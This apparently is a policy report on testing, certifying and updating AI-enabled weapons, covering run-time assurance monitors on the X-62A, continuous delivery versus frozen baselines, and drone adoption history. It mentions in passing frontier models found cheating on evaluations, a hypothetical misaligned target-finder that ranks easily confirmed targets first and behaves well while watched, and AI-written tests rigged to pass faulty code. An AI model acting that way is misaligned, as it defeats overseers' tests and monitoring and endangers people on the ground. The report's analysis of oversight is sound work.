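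Simulated results depend on how closely the simulator matches reality and on what its builders chose to score. AI agents flying simulated F-16s beat human pilots five times out of five, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). But engineers had not yet trained the agents to respect the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft, so the perfect score did not reflect whether they flew safely. Under the U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter, an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as the operational testing required before full production.

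### What changes when software learns

Engineers use machine learning mostly for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. Nobody can list the properties that make something a picture of a rocket launcher, so developers supply labelled examples and the software derives a rule from them. Testers can compare its answers with the labels, but they have no complete specification to check the rule against. If every launcher in the examples stood on sand, the software may have learned partly to recognise sand. It would still do very well on test pictures from the same desert, so the test would not reveal the flaw.

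Testers also cannot try every input. There are more than 10^30 possible black-and-white pictures just ten dots wide and ten high. Engineers can often show from a conventional program's code that it treats a whole range of inputs alike, but a large neural network may give different answers to two pictures that look the same to a person. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components.

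The battlefield then changes the mix of inputs. Suppose the corps commander's target-finder correctly identifies 99% of vehicles in the open but only 70% of those under camouflage nets. If 5% of the vehicles in the test set are under nets, it scores about 98%. If the enemy then covers 60% of its vehicles, the same software, without malfunctioning, gets about 82% right, and its failure rate rises from roughly one in 40 to nearly one in five. A larger test set drawn from the same pictures would have measured the 98% more precisely without revealing this drop.

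The National Academies call it "a certainty" that AI models in service will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) gives the usual standard that a test set should be large enough for meaningful statistics and representative of the data as a whole. But if that data came from peacetime exercises, a test set can meet the standard and still be a poor guide to how the model will perform in war.

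The National Academies propose monitoring a model in service, recording its inputs, retraining it and testing it again. They note that commercial systems for doing this often assume a fast, constant connection to a data centre, which units near the front may not have. Without that connection, the commander would be least able to correct her target-finder when conditions were changing fastest.

Connecting systems creates failures that no single component shows. A target-finder may work well with one drone's camera and badly with another's, or pass a doubtful identification to planning software that treats it as certain. Engineers may also have to compress a model to fit a small computer on a munition, which can change how the model behaves. Yet the commercial testing tools that the National Academies examined mostly measured a model's accuracy in isolation, and mainly for image recognition.

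Military testers' work is also harder because they usually did not build the software. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), who include an official from the test office, argue that many methods from AI research don't suit Pentagon programmes because developers and government testers work for separate organisations. A company's engineers can look at the training data and see what is missing from it, but a government tester may receive only the finished model unless the contract provides for more.

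### The Pentagon's guidance and its largest gap

When the National Academies reported in 2023, the Pentagon's test office had no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI. One of the office's officials told the National Academies that the department was "not where we need to be" even on machine learning, and asked, "How much testing is enough?" The study also found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, because developers retrain a model repeatedly instead of finishing it and handing it over.

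The office's main answer is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It deals with several of the problems above:

- Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data.
- Programme managers must make the developers' data and trained models available to testers.
- Testers must examine the model as part of the whole system, together with the people who use it, and subject it to techniques such as data poisoning.
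- Once troops have the system, testers must support timely detection of changes in its data, and ways to disengage it or return it to an earlier version.

The manual also warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. A test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to its design or training method in general.

These rules are sensible, but the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or to generative AI, which produces text, images and plans, although the office intends to extend it once test procedures for them mature. General test requirements still cover weapons that use these methods. But the frontier models that METR found cheating are generative AI, so the office's most detailed rules do not cover the kind of system in which evaluators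 have seen signs of unwanted aims. For example, the manual would apply to the part of a target-finder that recognises vehicles, but not to a language model that ranks them and explains its choices.

The Pentagon's developmental testers have since published two guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and the *DTE of AS Guidebook*, on autonomous systems, in September 2025. The guidebooks can spread good practice, but GAO notes that test guidance, unlike policy, is generally optional.

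### The X-62A and run-time assurance

Engineers can also pair complex control software that they cannot fully test with a simple, verified monitor that takes over when the software is about to cross a safe limit. This is called run-time assurance, and some of the most advanced work on it has used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that AI can fly.

DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported that AI agents first flew the jet in December 2022, with a safety pilot aboard to take control if anything went wrong. In September 2023 the jet fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The Air Force had prohibited machine learning in flight because of the risk, but the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, according to DVIDS, a military media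 service.

That record is encouraging but short. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so they were not repeated tests of the same system. Any weapon whose software keeps changing presents this difficulty. Even if an unchanged system had completed all 21 flights without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 13%. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

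An automatic monitor flew on the aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it works:

1. **Model the aircraft.** Engineers write equations that predict how the jet will move. Theirs are simplified, and ignore the wind.
2. **Turn each limit into a number.** In one test the jet had to stay above 18,700 feet. The safety margin was its altitude minus 18,700, so a negative margin meant that it had broken the limit. With several limits, the monitor uses the smallest margin.
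3. **Choose a backup manoeuvre.** The team used a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the jet away from a boundary without losing height.
4. **Look ahead.** The monitor predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. It finds the smallest margin along that path, h, and checks that the jet could complete the turn. As long as h is not negative, the jet still has a safe way out.
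5. **Blend the commands.** The jet receives (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup command, where λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive. The constant β sets how sharply the monitor steps in.

If β were 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup manoeuvre would supply less than 1% of the command at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero. The pilot would notice nothing in the middle of the permitted space but would gradually lose authority near its edge.

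The test pilot tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although a lag in the controls let the jet exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g. Fourteen clean trials alone would leave an upper bound of about 19% on the failure rate. The method's main strength is a mathematical proof that the aircraft stays within its limits whatever the pilot commands, provided the model is accurate and the backup manoeuvre works. The proof doesn't require engineers to understand the controller that the monitor supervises, so the method is well suited to a neural network.

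In these flights, however, the monitor supervised a human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a similar monitor to supervise a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. An earlier safety analysis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), planned a hypothetical flight test with a network in control. The plan kept a safety pilot aboard as well as the monitor, and included separate tests of the monitor with a scripted controller in place of the network.

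### Why a monitor cannot check the choice of target

Run-time assurance works for altitude because instruments measure altitude without relying on the AI, and engineers can specify the limit exactly and calculate when the jet will reach it. But whether a vehicle is a lawful and worthwhile target depends on who is inside, what they are doing and what the commander is trying to achieve, and no instrument measures these things. A monitor would need its own software to recognise targets, which would be about as hard to verify as the software it supervised. Two separate recognition systems might catch some of each other's mistakes, but if the same decoy fooled both, the monitor would not step in.

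The backup manoeuvre is also less certain. Holding fire is usually the safe choice for a loitering munition, but not for a ship under missile attack. Even where holding fire is safe, the monitor needs a way to detect when it is necessary.

A monitor could keep the Army's munition inside its box, stop the attack after an hour or forbid a strike within 500 metres of a hospital marked on a map. Those limits can prevent terrible accidents, and they match the limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09. But the munition would still select its own target within the box.

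### Testing for a limited use

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that the evidence only has to support a particular use of a weapon, with limits on the damage and human supervision, rather than prove the weapon safe in all conditions. If an officer checks every recommendation, for example, a commander might tolerate a target-finder that makes a serious error one time in a hundred, and about 300 trials without such an error would be enough to support that use. She could begin with one type of vehicle in one kind of terrain, withdraw the system when the data changed, and extend its use as evidence accumulated. Armed forces already put imperfect equipment into service in this way, and refusing every system without a proof of safety would rule out most weapons they own.

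This seems right for malfunctions, as long as the limits contain the damage. It is less convincing for a misaligned system, because monitoring helps only if the person watching can recognise what is going wrong. An officer who checks whether each target is genuine would approve every target on a list that put easily confirmed ones first. A system with hidden aims might also behave well while someone was watching.

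Success under supervision can also lead a commander to give a system more authority than the tests support. Six months without a serious mistake show how the software and the officer performed together, and the officer may have caught the worst errors before they did any harm. Yet the same record may make the officer's checks look unnecessary. If the commander wanted to let the target-finder act alone and could accept only one serious error in 10,000, she would need to test it without the officer, in about a hundred times as many trials.

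## Can a weapon be certified if its software changes every few weeks?

A certificate covers only the version that testers examined, so each later update makes the evidence behind it less relevant. Armed forces can test and certify a fixed version, called a frozen baseline, and field it unchanged. Or they can use continuous delivery, in which developers release small updates often and test each one. The Pentagon now prefers continuous delivery for its software. This method suits conventional code, which engineers can check piece by piece, but it gives much weaker assurance about a neural network that picks targets and that developers keep retraining.

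### What each method protects against

Freezing a weapon's software at the certified version protects troops from untested changes. Suppose the Army certifies version 1.0 of the corps commander's target-finder after six months of trials. Her staff learn that it confuses fuel trucks with rocket launchers at dusk, so they check those cases with extra care. If it contributes to a fatal mistake, investigators can run the same version again to find out why. Because the software is never updated, nobody can use an update to slip a fault into it.

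But version 1.0 goes out of date. The enemy learns its weaknesses and brings in vehicles that are new to it, while hackers find flaws in its code. Delays in fixing software can be dangerous. In 1991, a timing error caused a Patriot battery at Dhahran to miss an incoming Scud. GAO found that the Army had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the Scud struck. Continuous delivery helps protect against software going out of date, and Ukraine's rapid fielding of drones has strengthened the case for it. Small updates are also easier to diagnose and undo because little has changed since the last working version.

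### How the Pentagon updates its software

The main route is the software acquisition pathway. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) sets its rules. A programme must show that its software is fit for operational use within a year of first committing money to develop it, and must then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. One branch covers applications that run on commercial hardware or in the cloud, and the other covers software embedded in weapons, whose updates have to fit the weapon's schedule. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, programmes can use the pathway for any type of system, including weapons and decision support, and can buy hardware separately by another route. The Army could therefore buy its loitering munition's airframe in the traditional way and the seeker's software through the pathway.

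The pathway removes some oversight, because a programme that uses it does not count as a major defence acquisition programme, however much it costs. But all the Department of Defense's standards for safety-critical software still apply, and the test office still approves the test strategies of programmes on its oversight list.

The one-year deadline also limits what a team can build. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, points out that safe and secure software needs a lot of design and verification before its first release. Using data from past projects, it estimates that a release built in under a year is unlikely to exceed about 28,000 "equivalent" lines of code, a measure that counts a reused line as less than a new one. That may be enough for a useful tool, but probably not for all the software in a complex weapon.

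Updates pass through an automated pipeline, a chain of programs that builds, tests and delivers each new version. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) sets out the checks along the way. For an update to the target-finder, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Build.** A developer changes the code. Automated tools test each small piece and scan it for known security flaws.
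2. **Regression tests.** The pipeline reruns old tests to check that whatever worked before still works. It does this after the build, again in a test environment and once more before the software goes live.
3. **Operational checks.** Users and testers try the new version in realistic conditions. If the pipeline's data cannot show that it would work in combat, the service's test organisation must run an independent test.
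4. **Deployment.** The programme manager decides whether troops receive it.
5. **Monitoring.** Operators watch how it performs. Testers must already have confirmed that the team can roll it back to an earlier version.

The National Academies advise programmes to build a testable version of the whole system at least daily, so that developers find faults soon after introducing them.

Before a system runs on a military network, an official must normally accept its cybersecurity risk and sign an authorisation to operate. Repeating this for every fortnightly release would be impractical. Under a continuous authorisation, the official instead approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team may release updates as long as the evidence stays satisfactory. This approval concerns security, and the Department of Defense states in its software manual that the process behind it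 does not replace operational testing. A weapon could therefore have a current authorisation without any recent evidence that it strikes the right targets.

### The instruction of September 2026

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), has been in force since 8 September and makes the pathway the preferred route for all software acquisition programmes. Teams must treat testing and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates" and delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. Operational testers must accept validated results from automated tests, and data from systems already in use, if these are realistic enough. The government must still run periodic independent cyber tests, and operational testing may not replace developmental testing.

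Under continuous delivery, troops already have the system and the next version is on its way unless someone stops it, whereas with a frozen baseline they get nothing until an official signs. The programme manager still decides on each deployment, but 26 decisions a year about small changes can easily become routine, and programme managers want to deliver. The view that military caution acts as a brake depends on officials withholding authority until they have good evidence, and continuous delivery gives them fewer natural occasions to do so.

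The instruction is stricter about AI-written code, which counts as unverified input. This code must pass the same or similar reviews and security tests as human code. So must any automated tests that AI writes, because an AI that misunderstood a requirement could write both faulty code and a test that the faulty code passes. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software.

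These rules will place a heavy load on human reviewers. In February 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI coding tools for use across the department, according to MeriTalk. Code.mil, a Pentagon site for software developers, warns that generative AI shifts developers "from creators to reviewers". If AI triples the amount of code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change will get about a third of the attention. The instruction specifically requires a person to approve an AI-generated change only if it affects security or safety, so whether a change gets that approval depends on how the team classifies it. A team might class a change to the order of the target list as a display change, for example, even though the order influences which targets an officer considers.

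### Thirteen updates during one test campaign

Suppose testers spend 26 weeks examining the target-finder while its developers update it every fortnight. By the time the testers report on the version they started with, developers have replaced it 13 times. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a harmful change that nobody notices, the chance that at least one of the 13 did so is:

1 − 0.98^13 ≈ 23%

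If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a harmful change, the chance of at least one such change over a year of 26 updates is about 41%. The 2% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how quickly a small risk per update can build up. It assumes that the updates are independent, and it counts a harmful change even if a later update removes it.

Better automated tests would help a lot. If they caught nine in ten of these changes, the chance per update would fall to 0.2% and the yearly chance to about 5%. But it would be hard to prove that the tests are this good. By the rule of 3/n, the Army would need about 1,500 updates without the tests missing a harmful change to show that the rate was below 0.2%. At 26 updates a year, that would take almost 58 years. The Army would also need another way to detect harmful changes, to know that the tests had missed none.

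Freezing the software avoids this risk but can leave troops using a version with a known fault. Suppose camouflage nets again cut the target-finder's accuracy to about 82%. If developers could correct this in two weeks but the Army insisted on a full test campaign first, troops would spend half a year with the less accurate version. An army might reasonably prefer the riskier update, especially if an officer checked every recommendation.

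### Why retraining differs from patching

Engineers divide a conventional program into parts with defined connections, so testers know where to look first after a change. If engineers correct an error in the map display, they can trace which other parts use it, test those closely and rerun the old tests on the rest. This can still miss problems, because one faulty line can cause a failure in a distant part of the program.

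With a neural network, it is much harder to tell which tests need repeating after a change. Retraining adjusts parameters that the network uses for many judgments, so teaching it to recognise a new launcher can change how it classifies ambulances, even if none of the new pictures contains an ambulance. Testers therefore have to examine its behaviour as a whole again, not just how well it recognises the launcher.

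An average score can also hide the damage. Suppose the old version identified 9,800 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and the retrained version identifies 9,850. The new version may have corrected 150 old errors and made 100 new ones, and all 100 might be ambulances that it mistakes for launchers. Regression testing of a retrained model should therefore compare the two versions picture by picture, with separate limits for the errors that would do the most harm.

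Test pictures also become less reliable with reuse. If developers learn after every release whether they passed, they will gradually fit the model to the test, even if they never see the pictures. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI partly addresses this by calling for the hidden test set to grow over time. The manual also requires testers to establish when and how often developers train each model, and to identify the regression tests needed each time.

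Retraining could change a model's aims as well as its accuracy. After an update, a targeting system might start ranking easily confirmed targets first, and a regression test that checked only whether the targets were real would miss the change.

### Certifying the process or the range of change

Automated regression tests could probably meet Directive 3000.09's requirement to retest a changed weapon after a minor patch. But the Army couldn't update a weapon every two weeks if it had to repeat a full test campaign after each retraining. There are two main proposals for avoiding this.

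One option is to certify the update process. Officials would approve a team's pipeline and tests, then accept whatever versions came out. Continuous authorisation already does something like this for security, where scanners can search for many known kinds of flaw. No scanner can search for a bad choice of target in the same way, and the 58-year calculation shows how hard it would be to justify trusting a process on its record alone. An approved pipeline would also attract attackers, since an enemy who got into it might reach every weapon it updates. The Department of War therefore treats pipelines as critical infrastructure and requires teams to test them against attack.

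The other proposal is to certify a range of permitted changes. Officials would agree in advance what developers may alter and what would trigger new tests. In its manual on testing AI, the Department of Defense adopts part of this idea by requiring programme managers to set criteria for further operational tests after a system is fielded. For the loitering munition, developers might be allowed to retrain the seeker on new pictures of the same launcher, provided it still found nine launchers in ten and mistook no ambulance in the hidden test set for a launcher. A new type of target or a new camera would trigger a full test campaign.

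This seems the better proposal for weapons, because it ties approval to what the munition does. But it covers only the behaviour that testers measure, and small changes can add up. If each update altered 1% of a model's answers at random, up to 23% could have changed after 26 updates, though no single update looked substantial. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one officials originally certified, as well as with the previous one.

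The Army could also freeze some parts of the weapon and update others. The run-time monitor could stay fixed for years while developers retrained the seeker it supervises, so a bad update to the seeker could not send the munition outside its box.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) concludes that the software pathway is a viable basis for buying AI, but that its AI-specific controls are scattered across supplementary documents. A programme manager could follow the main instruction carefully and still miss the rules on retraining.

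### Models that the military does not control

These methods assume that the military knows when a model changes and can find out how. The supplier of a commercial frontier model decides what to train it on and when to replace it. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service gives all Pentagon staff access to such models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI Toward Speed*, a summary by the hardware vendor Sealevel.

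The Department of Defense's rules on testers' access to a developer's data and models do not cover generative AI, and companies guard both closely. A government tester may get little more than a version number, which is useful only if the supplier changes the number every time it changes the model.

The military can still freeze a commercial model by keeping a copy on its own network and deciding when to replace it. NSPM-11 supports this by banning suppliers from making unapproved changes. But a frozen frontier model soon falls behind its successors, and officials will feel pressure to upgrade from the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed agenda". A new generation of model may share little with the old one, so the old test results are weak evidence about how it will behave, and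 testers should treat it as a new system.

Even an unchanged model can behave differently if its users change its written instructions, the documents it searches or the tools it can operate. If a commander's staff connected a certified language model to the artillery network, its parameters would stay the same, but it could do far more damage. A frozen baseline would therefore have to include the model's connections as well as the model itself.

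### Which uses suit which method

The best argument for continuous delivery is that known faults kill people too, and a certificate doesn't fix them. The best argument for freezing the software is that some errors can't be undone, since rolling back an update doesn't reverse a strike on an ambulance. Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether someone can catch a mistake before it does harm.

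| Use | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics and office software | Continuous delivery | Users notice most errors and can correct them |
| Security patches to a weapon's conventional code | Fast updates with regression tests, with the rest frozen | The flaws are urgent and engineers can trace most effects of a change |
| A target-finder whose recommendations an officer checks | Retraining within an agreed range, every few months | The officer can catch some errors, but needs time to learn each version's habits |
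| Software that selects targets on its own | A frozen baseline, with a new test campaign after retraining | Nobody may be able to stop a mistaken strike |
| Run-time monitors and shut-off controls | A frozen baseline | They must work when an update to something else goes wrong |

Neither freezing the software nor fully retesting every update works well for an autonomous munition used against an enemy that changes its decoys every month. A frozen seeker would soon be useless, and one that developers retrained every fortnight would never complete a full test campaign. The Army could go back to having an operator choose each launcher to strike until testing caught up, but heavy jamming would often make that impossible.

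## Have pilots and their services held back unmanned aircraft?

Armed forces may also resist a machine for reasons that have little to do with tests, such as the threat it poses to someone's job or standing. If they do, military culture might slow the spread of AI even where testing could not. The history of unmanned aircraft gives only limited support to the familiar claim that the US Air Force neglected drones for decades because pilots ran it and wanted to keep flying. Cost, weak technology and a lack of missions account for much of the delay, and the Air Force adopted its most famous drone before the aircraft worked properly.

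### Air Force drones before the Predator

In 2008 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, complained that the Air Force had refused in 1992 to help the CIA, which he led at the time, pay for "a vehicle without a pilot". But the Air Force had flown such vehicles for decades. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard 2010) counts more than 3,400 combat flights by its drones in the 1960s and early 1970s. During bad weather in December 1972, the Air Force relied almost entirely on drones to see what its bombs had hit in Vietnam. Few outsiders knew this, because much of the money came from the National Reconnaissance Office, an intelligence agency whose name was secret until 1992. That year the Air Force and the agency were winding down a huge stealth drone whose costs had soared, which may explain why the Air Force did not want to pay for another.

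Ehrhard looked for resistance from pilots and found none. He thinks the Air Force pursued drones "shamelessly, even irresponsibly" in the early 1970s, before the technology was ready. General George Brown, its chief of staff, told senators that the service had added nuclear missiles without much effect on pilots' jobs, and that he expected the same of drones. His answer suggests that pilots did not resist partly because they did not expect to lose anything.

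Ehrhard attributes the delay to other causes. Before satellite navigation, engineers had no cheap way for a drone to fix its position accurately. Satellites and the crewed U-2 spy plane already did much of the work that drones could do, and arms-control treaties hindered efforts to arm them. Drones also lacked supporters at every level of the service, from the flight line to the chief of staff. He does identify one cultural obstacle, combat officers' dislike of spending money on support aircraft. When budgets shrank after the Cold War, a senior fighter pilot said that the service could afford nothing "but shooters". But this attitude also hurt crewed reconnaissance aircraft, so the lack of a pilot was not the main objection.

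Ehrhard was working for the Air Force's chief of staff when the study appeared, and the generals he quotes had reason to deny that pilots had protected their jobs. Still, the Air Force sent drones on thousands of combat missions, which it would hardly have done if it had opposed them on principle.

### How the Air Force came to want the Predator

The Predator, a propeller-driven drone that could circle over an area for about a day, began outside the services. In the winter of 1992 the Joint Staff and civilian officials wanted constant surveillance of the former Yugoslavia, and they pushed the drone through with almost no input from the services' buyers. It first flew in July 1994 and was flying over the Balkans a year later. The Air Force and the Navy both declined to run the Balkan flights, so an Army-led unit ran them.

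Prejudice could explain their refusal, but so could the Predator's faults. Ice formed on its wings, the unit lost two aircraft within months, and any radar-guided air defence could threaten it. General Ronald Fogleman, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, still wanted it because he saw that Congress liked it and thought the Army would "just screw it up". In August 1995, months before the Pentagon decided which service should have the Predator, he formed a squadron to fly it and assigned experienced pilots.

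Fogleman won, but in early assessments the Pentagon's test office found the drone's reliability and its support for pilot training deficient, and did not examine whether the drone could survive enemy fire. The Air Force then had to spend millions of dollars bringing the contractor up to its standards. Rivalry with the Army had outweighed both any reluctance pilots felt and the drone's poor test results.

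Whittle (2022) traces the arming of the Predator from spring 1999 to its use in Afghanistan in October 2001. According to Gates, the United States had more than 5,000 drones by 2008, 25 times as many as in 2001.

Some of the strongest resistance came from politicians and industry. In 1996 Fogleman said that drones would entirely replace the U-2 by 2010, which would have ended a flying job for his own pilots. Members of Congress and Lockheed, the U-2's maker, fought the plan. In Ehrhard's account, they defended the crewed aircraft more to protect contracts than to keep pilots flying.

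### The Navy's strike drone that became a tanker

The Navy's decisions are better evidence of cultural resistance. In 2013 its experimental X-47B became the first jet drone to land on an aircraft carrier, and the Navy planned a successor that could strike targets. In 2016 it changed the planned aircraft to a tanker, now called the MQ-25, to refuel crewed jets in flight.

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who study why the US military buys the drones it does, discussed the project at the Hoover Institution in 2025. Macdonald said that the Navy's sense of identity was the strongest of any service's and the hardest to change, and that drones needed a champion inside the Navy. Schneider said that the Navy's carrier, surface and submarine communities mostly compete with one another, and that an unmanned aircraft did not fit neatly into that competition. Michael Horowitz, the moderator,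 noted that the Navy had never had a formal acquisition programme for an armed drone.

But the Navy also had practical reasons to change course. Officials disagreed about whether the drone should mainly carry out surveillance or strikes, and a stealthy bomber able to get through modern air defences would have cost far more than a simpler aircraft. The fleet also needed a tanker, because its fighters were using many of their flights to refuel one another. A tanker relieved pilots of a chore and left the strike missions to them, so the decision is consistent with both practical need and pilots' concern for their status. Status probably mattered more in the Navy than in the Air Force, but it is hard to say how much.

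### The troops who direct air strikes

A drone's mistakes can kill the troops beneath it, and some of those troops did not want to depend on one. Between 2014 and early 2015, Schneider and Macdonald surveyed and interviewed about 450 joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, who direct air strikes from the ground or help to do so. They asked respondents whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in different combat scenarios. Participants recruited others they knew (a snowball sample), so the results may not represent everyone who does this work.

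*Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) cites a finding that 63% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk. The preference was especially strong when the risk of friendly fire was high, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider*. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one A-10 attack aircraft with a pilot aboard than ten flown remotely. The aircraft were otherwise the same, so weaker weapons or engines cannot explain that choice.

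Some of the reasons were practical, such as the "soda straw" problem described by CNAS (2018), in which a drone's pilot sees sharp video of a small area but lacks the wide view from a cockpit. Others concerned the pilot. Some respondents imagined drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the troops below, but got a "warm fuzzy" feeling from a crewed aircraft overhead. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, therefore distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They could not establish how much confidence it takes to create trust.

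Askonas and Howard, the second of whom had directed air strikes in Iraq, replied that most respondents probably lacked experience with drones. The survey was inconclusive on this point. On average, drones made up only 20% of the aircraft that respondents had directed. Respondents above that average were slightly keener on drones, but if experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time. Support for drones also seemed higher among troops who had more contact with drone pilots, but that result was not statistically significant either. The sample may have been too small to detect a real effect.

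Askonas and Howard also point out that in Iraq and Afghanistan there was one documented case of a drone striking US troops, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft flew more missions, so these totals do not show which was safer. If crewed aircraft had caused 24 such incidents, for example, drones would have had the lower rate only if they had flown more than 4% of all missions.

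Opinion may have changed soon afterwards. A reply in War on the Rocks cites a commander's account of endless demand for drone strikes in the battle to retake Raqqa, even though other aircraft were available. Demand alone does not prove that troops trusted drones, since a drone can stay overhead for hours and troops under fire may take whatever is there. But it suggests that preferences stated in a survey may not limit the use of drones in battle.

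Every drone in the survey had a human pilot, so the results show what troops thought of a pilot who was far away and safe, not what they would think of an AI. An AI would lack even the remote pilot's human judgment, but software that advised a pilot overhead would still leave troops with the person they trusted.

### Who makes a service change?

Political scientists disagree about how armed forces adopt new ways of fighting. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that they rarely reform themselves, so civilians must force change on them unless a disastrous defeat does so first. Stephen Rosen gave officers the main role in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers create a path to promotion for younger ones who practise the new way of fighting.

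If Posen is right, a service left alone will hold autonomous weapons back, but determined political leaders can overcome its resistance. Rosen's theory implies instead that orders from above will achieve little until an officer can become a general by commanding autonomous systems.

In 1993 the Pentagon tried something close to Posen's remedy. It moved control of the services' budgets for reconnaissance aircraft, including drones, to a new Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office under civilian officials. The office never fielded the battlefield drone that was arguably its top priority for unmanned aircraft. It antagonised the services and Congress, lost its backers and closed in 1998. Ehrhard concludes that a service will not fully adopt a weapon unless it has a large say in designing it.

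The Predator supports each theory in part. Ehrhard accepts that the services would never have built it on their own, as Posen would expect. But it needed a general to give it a squadron, pilots and a regular budget, which fits Rosen better. At the Hoover Institution, Schneider gave another explanation, arguing that a service's identity largely determines what it buys in peacetime but that war makes it try machines it would otherwise ignore.

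### A machine that overrides the pilot

If pilots mainly cared about status, they should have hated a computer that takes the controls from them. Yet F-16 pilots came to accept one. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting the jet with an automatic ground-collision system, an early example in regular service of the run-time assurance that engineers later tested on the X-62A. It works like this:

1. A computer continuously predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
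2. It works out how late it can begin a recovery and still miss the ground.
3. If the pilot has not reacted by then, it rolls the wings level and pulls the jet up.
4. Once the jet is safe, it returns control to the pilot.

Pilots had worried that the system would interfere during low flying or combat. Engineers therefore ranked preventing a crash below doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. It has since saved pilots who blacked out or lost their bearings, and news of these rescues helped win over doubters.

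The pilots' trust depended on conditions that few AI systems meet. They knew what the system was meant to do, it seldom intervened without cause, and when it saved an aircraft, the success was obvious. The corps commander would have no such clear sign that her target-finder had put the right target first. The collision system also left pilots in charge of the mission, so they had little reason to fear for their status.

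### Drone wingmen

The Air Force's newest combat drones also leave a pilot in charge. These jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, carry weapons or sensors and fly with crewed fighters, and a pilot in one of the fighters directs them. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first versions. Both companies' prototypes flew in 2025, and the Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026. Horowitz noted at the Hoover Institution that the Air Force had not begun a comparable programme since the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, almost 20 years earlier.

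Schneider predicted there that the Air Force would adopt robots more readily if a pilot in a cockpit controlled them. The wingmen fit her prediction, so service culture seems to affect which drones the Air Force buys more than whether it buys them. But the present enthusiasm may not last. Ehrhard called the service's interest in drones "a cyclical phenomenon", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, with each burst followed by a decline.

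### A command to get round the services

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is trying to make the change permanent. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Combatant commands direct operations using forces that the services supply, but Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities" as well, so that it can speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. According to Vincent, Project Agincourt must direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026 and consult Congress by 31 December about the powers the command would need. The Pentagon would then nominate a commander in January 2027, and the command would start work that October.

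Vincent reports that creating the command requires authorisation in law. But Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the president may create a combatant command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. The command may need new legislation to get the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described, which are similar to those of Special Operations Command. If Congress does not pass it, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the Project Agincourt memo.

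In October the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 included a similar command, but only the Senate's version had the provision. Under Section 917, the command would have its own budget line, dedicated career fields and authority over operational testing. The testing authority deserves the most attention because a command whose purpose is to spread autonomous weapons would have less reason than an outside tester to report that a weapon was not ready.

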